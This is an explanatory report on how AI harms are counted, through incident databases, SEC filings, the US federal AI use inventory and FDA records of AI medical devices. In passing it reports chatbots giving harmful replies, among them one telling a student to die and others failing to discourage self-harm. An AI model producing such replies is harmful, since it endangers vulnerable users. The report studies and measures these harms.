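Scoring the stakes of an AI system requires some idea of how often it does harm. Public databases of AI incidents are the most obvious sources, but they draw mostly on news reports, so their counts depend on what journalists cover.

### How the databases work

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers to submit news articles, court filings and other reports. Editors group reports about the same event into one incident. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. Its incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026).

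The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, uses software instead. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gathers clusters of news articles, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. The models also label the industry, the type of harm and how autonomously the system acted. In early October 2026, the monitor listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards. One hazard was a speech in which SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, warned about superintelligent AI. The monitor can also count one event several times, because it may treat articles published more than four days apart as separate events.

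Editors at AIAAIC, a third database, choose cases by hand. They include controversies as well as incidents and label each case by sector, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) used 1,478 AIAAIC entries. The MIT tracker relabels the AIID's cases by cause, type of risk and severity, and collects none of its own.

Adding these totals would count many events twice. For *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged duplicates from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor and removed OECD entries in which no harm had occurred. That left 9,001 incidents since 2016.

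Breakdowns by sector are scarcer. Annotators from CSET, the Georgetown think tank, have labeled part of the AIID by hand. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* give these counts:

| Sector | All labeled incidents | Incidents that meet CSET's definition of AI harm |
|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 |
| Education | 15 | 6 |
| Health and social work | 15 | 7 |
| Defense | 2 | 1 |

The largest category, information and communication, has 82 incidents. Hiring has no category of its own because the categories are industries, and every industry hires. Atherton's grouping of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 gives a rough idea of how many involve hiring. Five concern employment, pricing or other economic harms, compared with 27 that concern scams and impersonation.

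The MIT tracker rates the severity of most incidents as negligible in most of its harm categories. It places 26% of incidents in the AI Act's high-risk tier and 5% in the prohibited tier, so more than two-thirds involve uses that the Act regulates lightly or not at all. The most common type of system in the tracker makes deepfake videos.

### Six filters between a harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a database. The wrongful arrest of Kimberlee Williams took almost five years to pass all six.

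The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which took up Kimberlee Williams's case, describes it in *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*. On June 23, 2021, officers in Oklahoma arrested Williams over fraudulent bank withdrawals in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Face recognition software had flagged her as a possible match for a suspect on bank security footage. She spent six months in jail.

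| Filter | Williams's case | Sector that probably loses most cases |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: someone can notice the harm | Williams knew she had never been to Maryland | Hiring: rejected applicants rarely know how they compared with others |
| Attribution: someone connects the harm to AI | Police allegedly hid the face recognition search from the court | Health: patients get worse for many reasons |
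| Recording: a record exists and survives | The arrest left warrants and jail records | Hiring: employers may not record how a score affected a decision |
| Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it | The ACLU published the case in April 2026 | Defense: militaries keep many records secret |
| Capture: the database picks up the report | The AIID added the case 19 days later | Education: many cases may reach only local news |
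| Scope: the case fits the database's definition | A wrongful arrest is clearly an alleged harm | Education: many cases fail a strict definition of harm |

Attribution seems to have been the hardest filter to pass in this case. StateScoop reports that an unknown third party ran the search, and the ACLU alleges that investigators did not mention it when they applied for the warrant.

Nobody has measured these losses by sector, so most of the last column is an educated guess. Scope is the exception, because the CSET labels offer some evidence. CSET's definition of harm excluded nine of the 15 incidents in education and eight of the 15 in health, but only two of the 16 in law enforcement.

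Differences between sectors compound at each filter. If half of the harms that reach each of the six filters pass it in one sector, and 80% do in another, about 1.6% of harms in the first sector and 26% in the second reach the database. The second sector would have about 17 times as many entries for the same amount of harm.

The filters also favor sudden events over slow ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* notes that harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event that anyone could report.

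### The denominator problem

Even a complete count of harms wouldn't show how dangerous a system is without a denominator, meaning a measure of how much it is used. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, contrasts self-driving cars, whose makers and regulators track miles driven, with hiring and health, where nobody counts the decisions that AI influences.

Crash counts for self-driving cars can rise even as the crash rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues find that reported US crashes nearly doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But they estimate that miles driven more than tripled, from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 crashes per million miles to 5.4.

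The 2025 mileage is uncertain because it depends on Waymo's share of all self-driving miles, and the estimate averages two figures for that share, 49% and 68%. Using 68% alone would cut the mileage to about 137 million and raise the rate to about 7.5 crashes per million miles, which is still lower than in 2024.

No similar calculation is possible for hiring. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but employers don't have to say when AI helped screen someone, and vendors don't report how many people their tools assess.

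In health, it is also unclear what to count. Santoro suggests three candidates: every output of an AI system, every clinical decision that it informed, and every patient encounter in which it was active. The choice can reverse a comparison. Take two invented hospital systems, an alarm that continuously monitors patients and a program that reads scans:

| System | Patients harmed | Outputs | Encounters | Harm per 1,000 outputs | Harm per 1,000 encounters |
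|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 30 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.03 | 3 |
| Scan reader | 20 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1 | 1 |

The scan reader is 33 times as dangerous as the alarm per output, but the alarm is three times as dangerous per encounter. The rate per encounter is probably more informative for a patient, since nobody chooses how many outputs an alarm produces. Comparisons between sectors have the same problem, because a scan, a job application and a police search are not equivalent units.

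### Asking a question that data can answer

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for working with such incomplete data. An analyst first writes a question with four parts, called SORT: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For example, among people US police arrest (subject) on leads from face recognition (opportunity), how many are wrongly arrested because of a false match (risk event) each year (timeframe)?

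The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available:

1. Direct measurements, such as mandatory crash reports.
2. Estimates that combine several partial sources.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. No estimate, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

A problem is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure both rise, and "mitigating" if exposure rises but harm per exposure falls. It is "concentrating" if exposure falls but harm per exposure rises, and "receding" when both fall. If the evidence is too weak, the trend is "unclassifiable."

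| Case study | Harm | Exposure | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car crashes | 537 → 1,021 | 57 million → 187 million miles | Mitigating |
| Chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it | 2.4 million → 4 million conversations | 4 million → 12 million conversations about self-harm | Mitigating |
| Wrongful arrests after face recognition | Unknown | Probably rising | Unclassifiable |
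| Deepfake investment scams | Probably rising | Probably rising | Unclassifiable |
| AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms | Unknown | Unknown | Unclassifiable |

Only the arrests belong to one of the five sectors compared here, and they could not be classified. Seven federal agencies ran about 60,000 face recognition searches up to April 2023, but state and local police run most searches, and nobody has a full count of those.

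The chatbot estimate relies heavily on data from one company, OpenAI. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to all major chatbots in the United States. They also used OpenAI's tests to estimate that chatbots responded badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. By this estimate, the share of these conversations that went badly fell from 60% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. If other companies' chatbots improved less than ChatGPT, the true decline was smaller.

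The rate of bad conversations also depends on the denominator. Four million bad conversations are a third of the 12 million about self-harm, but fewer than two for every 100 of the roughly 243 million people in the United States who used chatbots weekly by December 2025. If millions more people started using chatbots for homework, the second rate would fall even if the responses to people at risk did not improve.

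Mengesha and colleagues expressed their uncertainty by running simulations in which the true values could differ from the estimates. For chatbots, they assumed the harm figures could be off by a factor of two and the exposure figures by a factor of 1.5. The result was 59% for "mitigating," 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating." For cars, the result was 91% for "mitigating." These percentages are only as reliable as the assumed error ranges, which the researchers chose by judgment.

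"Mitigating" also doesn't prove that safeguards worked. The crash rate could fall because companies improved their software or because they added more miles on easy roads.

### Borrowing from disease surveillance

Health agencies have long had to interpret incomplete case counts. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, adapted their methods to the AIID in three steps:

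1. **Correct for delay.** Recent months look too safe because some reports have yet to arrive. If only half of all incidents usually appear within two months, the model doubles the count for the month that ended two months ago.
2. **Adjust for exposure**, such as miles driven.
3. **Adjust for media attention**, using Google searches where attention could distort the counts.

The model then assigns each month to one of six phases, from no known incidents through rapid expansion to rare and under control.

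California requires companies to report every self-driving car collision, which allows a test of this approach. The AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, and shifting one of them by up to six months to allow for late reporting didn't raise it much. Months fell in the same phase in both sources 15% of the time, compared with 10% expected by chance. This gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.06, which means almost no agreement beyond chance.

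Self-driving cars get far more news coverage than most AI systems, which is a serious problem for inferring trends from news reports. Abraham and colleagues conclude that expert panels should determine the phase, with the model as one input. To illustrate this, they identify three turning points in California from the AI Incident Database (AIID) alone, including Waymo's first incident there in 2016 and Cruise's exit in 2023. But they already knew the industry's history, so this was not a blind test.

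They also studied 296 deepfake incidents, for which no official count exists. To estimate exposure, they used the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. The adjusted risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. That could be an early warning that raw counts would miss, but bookmarks are a poor measure of how many people make or see deepfakes. The problem's classification is also uncertain, because the same months were "unmitigated" under a simplified set of phases but "mitigated" under the full set. The two labels would suggest quite different policies.

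### What companies tell their investors

If the news misses many incidents, companies' own disclosures might fill some of the gaps. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether SEC filings from before and after 1,901 incidents mentioned the kinds of harm that the companies' AI systems had caused.

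Two incidents involving Google's parent company, Alphabet, show how the matching worked. In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Alphabet's filings had already warned of that type of risk, so the incident counted as covered. That month, changes to Google's search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. No filing mentioned that type of risk before or afterwards, so it counted as missed.

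| Did filings mention the type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies disclose harms that could cost them money. This explanation fits most of the pattern, but the researchers had no cost data, so they can't rule out that companies left out some expensive risks.

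The share of incidents not covered in filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a filing counted as covering an incident even if it only warned about that type of risk in general terms, and companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

SEC filings are a particularly weak source for the five sectors. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk in advance for 58% of incidents where they supplied the AI, but 24% of those where they only used it, as employers and hospitals usually do. Police forces, public schools and armies don't file with the SEC. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no SEC-registered company.

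### Why companies and governments share so little

The AIID's founder expected companies and governments to build and share their own databases. Eight years later, McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* why this has largely not happened.

Companies know the most about their own failures, but a detailed record of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit. This risk is growing as courts apply product liability law to software. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar cases were pending. McGregor suggests that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements. That might make products safer, but outside researchers would be unable to count the incidents.

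Governments already share data on security flaws, but sharing data on AI harms is politically harder. Companies generally accept the sharing of security data because it helps them defend their systems, whereas data on harms could help people sue them. McGregor therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents and expand later. This approach is probably realistic, but at first it would do little for a rejected job applicant or a student whom software wrongly flagged for cheating.

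### What the counts can support

Incident reports are good evidence that a type of harm exists. One well-documented case is enough to show that a false face recognition match can put an innocent person in jail.

Incident databases can also show the minimum number of times a harm has occurred. According to the ACLU of Georgia, Williams is the fourteenth person in the United States known to have been wrongly arrested after a face recognition error, so there have been at least 14 such arrests. A minimum is only as reliable as the cases counted, and the AIID includes allegations and near misses.

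Trends in harm are harder to read from incident databases because the share of harms they record can change. If 1,000 people are harmed every year and the recorded share rises from 2% to 4%, the count doubles even though the harm stays the same. Booth reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) that incidents in the AIID grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, partly because journalists paid more attention to AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that single incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine, which would lower the count. Editors' choices also affect the count. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, because Atherton, an editor, searched its local news for older cases.

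The counts can't show which sector is most dangerous. In the CSET labels, law enforcement has 16 incidents and defense has two. If the database recorded one in ten law enforcement incidents but only one in 100 defense incidents, the real numbers would be 160 and 200, and defense would rank first. Even perfect counts would not measure severity. The AIID has one incident each for a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part, and an allegation that the company Eightfold AI secretly scored job applicants.

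## What does the US federal AI inventory show?

Incident databases count harms, but a comparison also needs data on safeguards, collected the same way in every sector. The US government's annual inventory of its own AI comes closest to providing this. Agencies answer the same safeguard questions about AI that reads hospital scans, recognizes faces or screens résumés. According to FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*, the inventory began with an executive order from the first Trump administration, and Congress made it law in 2022.

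The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* attributes 215 of the high-impact uses to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the total 69% above 2024's, but some of that growth is only better reporting. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, mostly because it began listing research projects, the agency told FedScoop for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

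Agencies describe their own systems, so the inventory shows which safeguards they report, but not whether agencies carried them out or whether the safeguards worked. GAO, Congress's auditor, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 earlier inventories it checked.

### Who has to answer

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system, as well as most research, both basic and applied. The inventory therefore can't be used to compare military AI with AI in other fields.

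For every other use, the agency states the purpose, the stage of development and whether the use is high-impact. Agencies must answer nine further questions only for uses that are both high-impact and fully deployed. These questions follow the seven minimum practices in OMB's memo M-25-21, and one of them covers the system's possible impacts.

The high-impact label is the inventory's only measure of stakes, and it covers very different uses. At the VA, it applies both to software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and to a voice bot for call centers.

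### The "seven in ten" misreading

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register built from OMB's data file, tabulates the answers for all 445 high-impact uses:

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
| Monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
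| Operator training | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeals | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

For each safeguard, roughly seven in ten inventory entries have no response. AI Analytics mistakes this share of entries for a share of agencies. Agencies did not have to respond for about half of those entries.

Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, studied the same file and found that agencies left the question about possible impacts blank for 102 deployed high-impact uses. These were 44.9% of all deployed high-impact uses, which puts the total at about 227. The other 218 high-impact uses were mostly in development, on trial or retired, and agencies did not have to answer the questions for them.

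VA left 94 of the 102 blanks. Other agencies left the question blank for only eight of their roughly 133 deployed high-impact uses, or 6%.

The next table shows the share of uses with each safeguard in place, recalculated on the assumption that all the answers came from deployed uses and none from VA.

| Safeguard in place | All 445 | 227 deployed | 133 deployed outside VA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | 10% | 20% | 34% |
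| Impact assessment | 8% | 16% | 28% |
| Independent review | 8% | 16% | 28% |
| Monitoring | 9% | 18% | 30% |
| Operator training | 10% | 20% | 34% |
| Fail-safe | 8% | 16% | 28% |
| Appeals | 4% | 7% | 12% |

These shares are probably slightly too high, because agencies seem to have answered for a few uses when they didn't have to. For operator training, Das and colleagues report 18.1% of deployed uses instead of 20%.

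The correction shifts the problem from missing answers to unfinished safeguards. Agencies outside VA mostly did answer, but they usually reported that the safeguard was still in progress, even though the system was already in use. These unfinished safeguards probably also explain why Brookings finds that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lack some required information, a figure far too high to come from blanks alone.

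Appeals were the least common safeguard even after the correction. Some of the gap is legitimate, since a patient has little to appeal when software improves a scanner's image. But leaving out all 34 uses marked "not applicable" raises the share with appeals outside VA to only about 16%.

### Differences between agencies

Agencies left the topic blank for many uses, so the agency is often the best available guide to a use's sector, though a rough one. VA labels only 166 of its 367 entries as health and medical, so at least 49 of its 215 high-impact uses have another label or none.

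| Agency | All uses | High-impact | Share | Training for operators of deployed high-impact uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% | Blank for every use |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% | In progress for every use |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% | In place for many uses |
| Social Security | 33 | 9 | 27% | In place for many uses |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% | Few deployed uses |
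| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% | No deployed uses |

On this evidence, safeguards look weakest in health and somewhat better in law enforcement. But agencies often gave one answer for all their systems, so the differences in the table may mostly reflect how departments fill in forms. In many of its entries, the Justice Department answered every safeguard question with the same statement, that the person in charge had relied on the department's AI governance practices.

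Some answers also disappeared with no sign that the system had changed. In 2024, VA reported that its Care Assessment Needs Score used patients' race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025, it left the questions about data and demographic variables blank. Das and colleagues compared responses to four questions that the same systems had to answer in both years. The Justice Department provided 89% of the answers that were new in 2025, and 84% of the answers that had disappeared were VA's.

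### Tracking the same systems over time

Most entries have no identifier that carries over from one year to the next, so Das and colleagues had to match them by other means:

1. They linked entries from the same agency whose titles were identical, or nearly so. This gave 1,162 matches between 2024 and 2025.
2. They scored the remaining pairs by similarity. The title counted for 72%, the description for 20% and the office for 8%.
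3. An algorithm chose the combination of pairs with the best total score, using each entry at most once.
4. One researcher read the 186 most plausible pairs and accepted 170.

The last step mattered because the scores alone didn't reliably show whether two names referred to the same system. "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90", which were the same system, scored 0.51, only slightly higher than the 0.48 for "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", which were different systems.

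The Trump administration replaced two older labels, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting," with "high-impact." An agency can also label a use "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact" if it belongs to a listed category, such as medical devices, but the agency decides it doesn't meet the definition of high-impact.

| Label in 2024 | Uses | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed, but not high-impact | Not high-impact |
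|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-impacting only | 102 | 78 | 14 | 10 |
| Safety-impacting only | 17 | 11 | 2 | 4 |
| Both | 153 | 139 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 272 | 228 | 16 | 28 |

Of the 272 uses, 44 (16%) left the top category and no longer had to answer the safeguard questions. Uses flagged only for rights left more often (24%) than those flagged for both rights and safety (9%). Thirteen uses with neither label in 2024 became high-impact.

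Brookings separately matched entries by agency and name and got nearly the same result. Of the flagged uses it could match, 85% stayed in the top category. It counted 32 downgrades, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Both counts could miss a system that its agency renamed and downgraded at the same time.

Agencies often gave little or no explanation for these changes. They had to give a written reason for moving a use to "presumed, but not high-impact", but not for moving it straight to "not high-impact", and they gave none for 18 of the 28 uses they moved straight there. The required reasons were often generic. Across the whole 2025 inventory, agencies justified the "presumed, but not high-impact" label for 109 uses with only 69 different texts. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its uses with that label, and it only restates that the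 output is not a principal basis for a significant decision.

Some labels are inconsistent. PATTERN, a tool that scores how likely federal prisoners are to reoffend, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. Within the Department of Justice, the Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. Both entries were labeled rights-impacting in 2024. VA also gave different labels to two ultrasound products from the same line, Vivid iq and Vivid E80/E90/E95, although it reported the same output for both.

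### The April 2026 deadline

The deadline for the minimum practices was April 3, 2026. OMB last updated its combined file on April 14, so the figures above exclude most of what agencies did in response.

VA made the largest change. It answered all nine questions for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved another four back to development or into retirement, as FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports. These 94 uses account for all of VA's blanks. If nothing else changed, the share of deployed high-impact uses with no answer about possible impacts fell from 45% to under 4%. A researcher using OMB's file would conclude that federal health AI had almost no reported safeguards, while one using VA's website a few weeks later would find every field filled in. Neither would know whether VA had just introduced the safeguards or only just reported them.

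An agency could fill in every field of the inventory and still report unfinished safeguards. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring as in progress and the independent review as not done. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses.

Some agencies instead reclassified high-impact uses as "not high-impact." The Department of Energy did this for both of its deployed high-impact uses, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. These changes may well be correct, since general office software is rarely used to decide anyone's rights, but they also ended the agencies' duty to report safeguards for these systems.

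The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose deployed high-impact uses included the face-matching app Mobile Fortify, posted its update only in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found most of the safeguard answers filled in, along with several changes that are harder to assess:

- Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity app for travelers. It gave no reason and erased the safeguard answers it had published earlier.
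- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a license plate reader from "deployed" back to "pilot," which can exempt it from the minimum practices, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025.
- ICE disclosed that it had deployed a high-impact translation tool in June 2025. The earlier inventory had listed the tool, which ICE used in immigration interviews, as still in development.
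- ICE retired Hurricane Score, which rated how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending.

Hurricane Score had been in use since 2019. In 2024 ICE reported a way for people to contest its results, but in 2025 it reported that the law ruled out appeals. It did not explain the change.

### Why the high-impact shares differ

HHS runs public health programs and has the most AI uses of any agency, yet it labels under 1% of them high-impact, compared with 59% at VA. The gap might exist because the agencies do different work, read the definition differently or want to avoid the duties that come with the label.

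Agencies do different work, which clearly explains part of the gap. A VA spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that a large proportion of the department's AI uses are FDA-cleared medical devices (*VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI*, 2025), and OMB presumes that medical devices are high-impact. VA had 138 active uses in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026), so its 94 deployed high-impact uses made up 68% of them. NASA, which has one high-impact use, says its number is low because most of its AI is still in research.

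Work can't be the whole explanation, because the same tool sometimes gets two labels, as PATTERN did. HHS also changed how it labeled its own systems. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* traced four uses that HHS had flagged in 2024 and found none in the top category in 2025. One would give a first score to essays from nursing scholarship applicants. HHS didn't even list it as presumed high-impact, although a low first score could mean that nobody reads an essay carefully.

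If every use listed as "presumed, but not high-impact" were counted as high-impact, the high-impact share would rise from 0.4% to 3.4% at HHS, which has 13 such uses, and from 36% to 46% at Justice. The gap between the agencies would remain, so it must come mostly from differences in their work or from uses that HHS never considered for the high-impact label, rather than from these documented judgment calls.

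OMB's "principal basis" test leaves much room for interpretation, although human oversight alone doesn't exempt a use. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM reasons that when an official independently reviews the data and the logic, the review supplies the justification for the decision.

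FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM wanted to reassure agencies it considered overly cautious. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objects that a tool that summarizes and recommends candidates will have a large influence on who gets the job. The objection is strong because personnel and banking professionals in the experiment followed a biased system as readily as a fair one. OPM's argument works only if the review is independent, but for the 2025 inventory OMB didn't ask how officials weigh the AI's output. It also dropped a question from the 2024 edition about whether the AI could act without human involvement.

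Avoidance is the hardest explanation to test, because nobody can observe motives. If agencies downgraded uses to escape the safeguard duties, they should have downgraded deployed uses most often, since only those had to comply. The numbers in Das and colleagues' study allow a rough check. Of the 171 flagged uses that were deployed in both years, 13 (7.6%) moved to "presumed, but not high-impact," compared with three (3%) of the other 101 flagged uses. This difference is consistent with avoidance, but with so few cases it could easily be chance, and it leaves out the 28 uses that moved straight to "not high-impact." The scholarship tool at HHS also counts against avoidance, since it was still in development and had no immediate duties to escape.

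Outside checks of the labels are rare. In September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration examined an AI pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans. The agency had reported no high-impact uses and had left the pilot out of its inventory. The inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though it could flag people's loans as fraudulent (FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026)).

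One disputed case can't show how common such errors are. Researchers could estimate this by drawing a random sample of entries from each agency and having two people label them without seeing the agency's choice. Until someone does this, the share of uses labeled high-impact is a poor measure of how much is at stake in an agency's use of AI, and comparing safeguards only among those uses favors agencies that apply the label less often.

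## How well do safeguards match the stakes in health?

The evidence on health is firmer than the federal inventory, because the FDA lists the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorized and publishes summaries of what most makers submitted. Researchers have matched this list with clinical trials, recalls and injury reports. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) reports 1,614 authorizations by June 2026, 76% of them in radiology. Some of the 1,614 cover new versions of the same product, so there are closer to 1,200 distinct devices.

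### Testing before use

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every device on the list in December 2025.

| Evidence | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication of the trial | 12 | 0.9% |
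| Patient outcomes, such as deaths or serious illness | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the 34 trials measured accuracy, such as how often the software detected a disease. Companies sponsored 32 of them, and nearly three-quarters enrolled fewer than 500 people. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial.

These figures understate how much research exists. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials through registration numbers in FDA summaries, which would miss trials that began after authorization, and counted publications only from those trials. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) searched by product and company name instead and found peer-reviewed research on 272 of 691 devices (39%). In Europe, *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) found papers on 66%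 of 173 radiology products in 2023, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. But only 31% of the products had research on anything beyond accuracy, such as doctors' decisions, patients' health or costs. Published research on AI devices is therefore fairly common, but little of it examines whether patients do better.

European law requires clinical evidence for these products, but the evidence isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how well makers tested the remaining third. The requirement may also loosen. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the European Commission's proposal would allow studies that haven't been peer-reviewed and make it easier to rely only on non-clinical data, such as computer simulations.

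Testing may match the stakes even without outcome trials. About a quarter of the FDA's authorizations are for imaging equipment, such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners, with AI built in. If the AI only removes noise from a picture, tests of image quality may be enough. The shortage of tests under realistic conditions is more worrying. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, found evidence of prospective testing, which follows patients forward instead of using old records, for only 33 of 717 radiology devices (5%). Only 56 (8%) had a test that included a human operator. Radiologists sometimes follow wrong suggestions, as the mammogram experiment described earlier found, so the software's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well radiologist and software will work together.

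### A trial with 106,000 women

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, is an example of much stronger testing. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI, which scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, so riskier scans got more human review.

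The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and screening may have missed. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women against 93. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. AI-supported screening also found a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%, with no more false alarms. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports the same specificity, 98.5%, in both groups. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

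Interval cancers are also too rare for small trials to settle such questions. At these rates, a trial of 500 women would yield about one. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that makers run outcome trials with at least 2,000 patients after authorization, but in breast screening a trial of 2,000 would yield only three or four interval cancers. The size of a trial should depend on how common the harm is.

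The Swedish trial doesn't show whether women live longer, and it tested one product, Transpara. A competitor could get 510(k) clearance in the United States without running a similar trial.

### Does the evidence rise with risk?

FDA device classes can't show how well safeguards match the stakes, because nearly all AI devices are in the same class. Lin and colleagues list all 691 of their devices as class II, and *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, which covers 2024, reports the same class for all 168 of its devices. According to *Two decades of growth and trends in the FDA authorization*, class II contains 99% of the devices the agency reviews, from surgical gloves to knee replacements.

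The route to market varies slightly more. The next table combines counts from Alshahrani, review times from *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, and reporting rates from Lin and colleagues.

| Route | Authorizations | Median review time | Summaries that report a safety assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 1,553 | 134 days | 27% of 668 |
| De Novo | 40 | 264 days | 55% of 20 |
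| Premarket approval | 21 | 349 days | 2 of 3 |

The FDA takes longer to review devices on its stricter routes, and the makers of those devices more often report a safety assessment. Lin and colleagues found no such pattern for bias assessments, which makers reported for only 9% of devices.

This is weak evidence that higher-stakes devices get more testing, partly because the De Novo route is for new kinds of devices, which aren't necessarily more dangerous. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo decisions created product categories that later received 181 clearances through 510(k), the lighter route. The later devices presumably do similar jobs with similar stakes.

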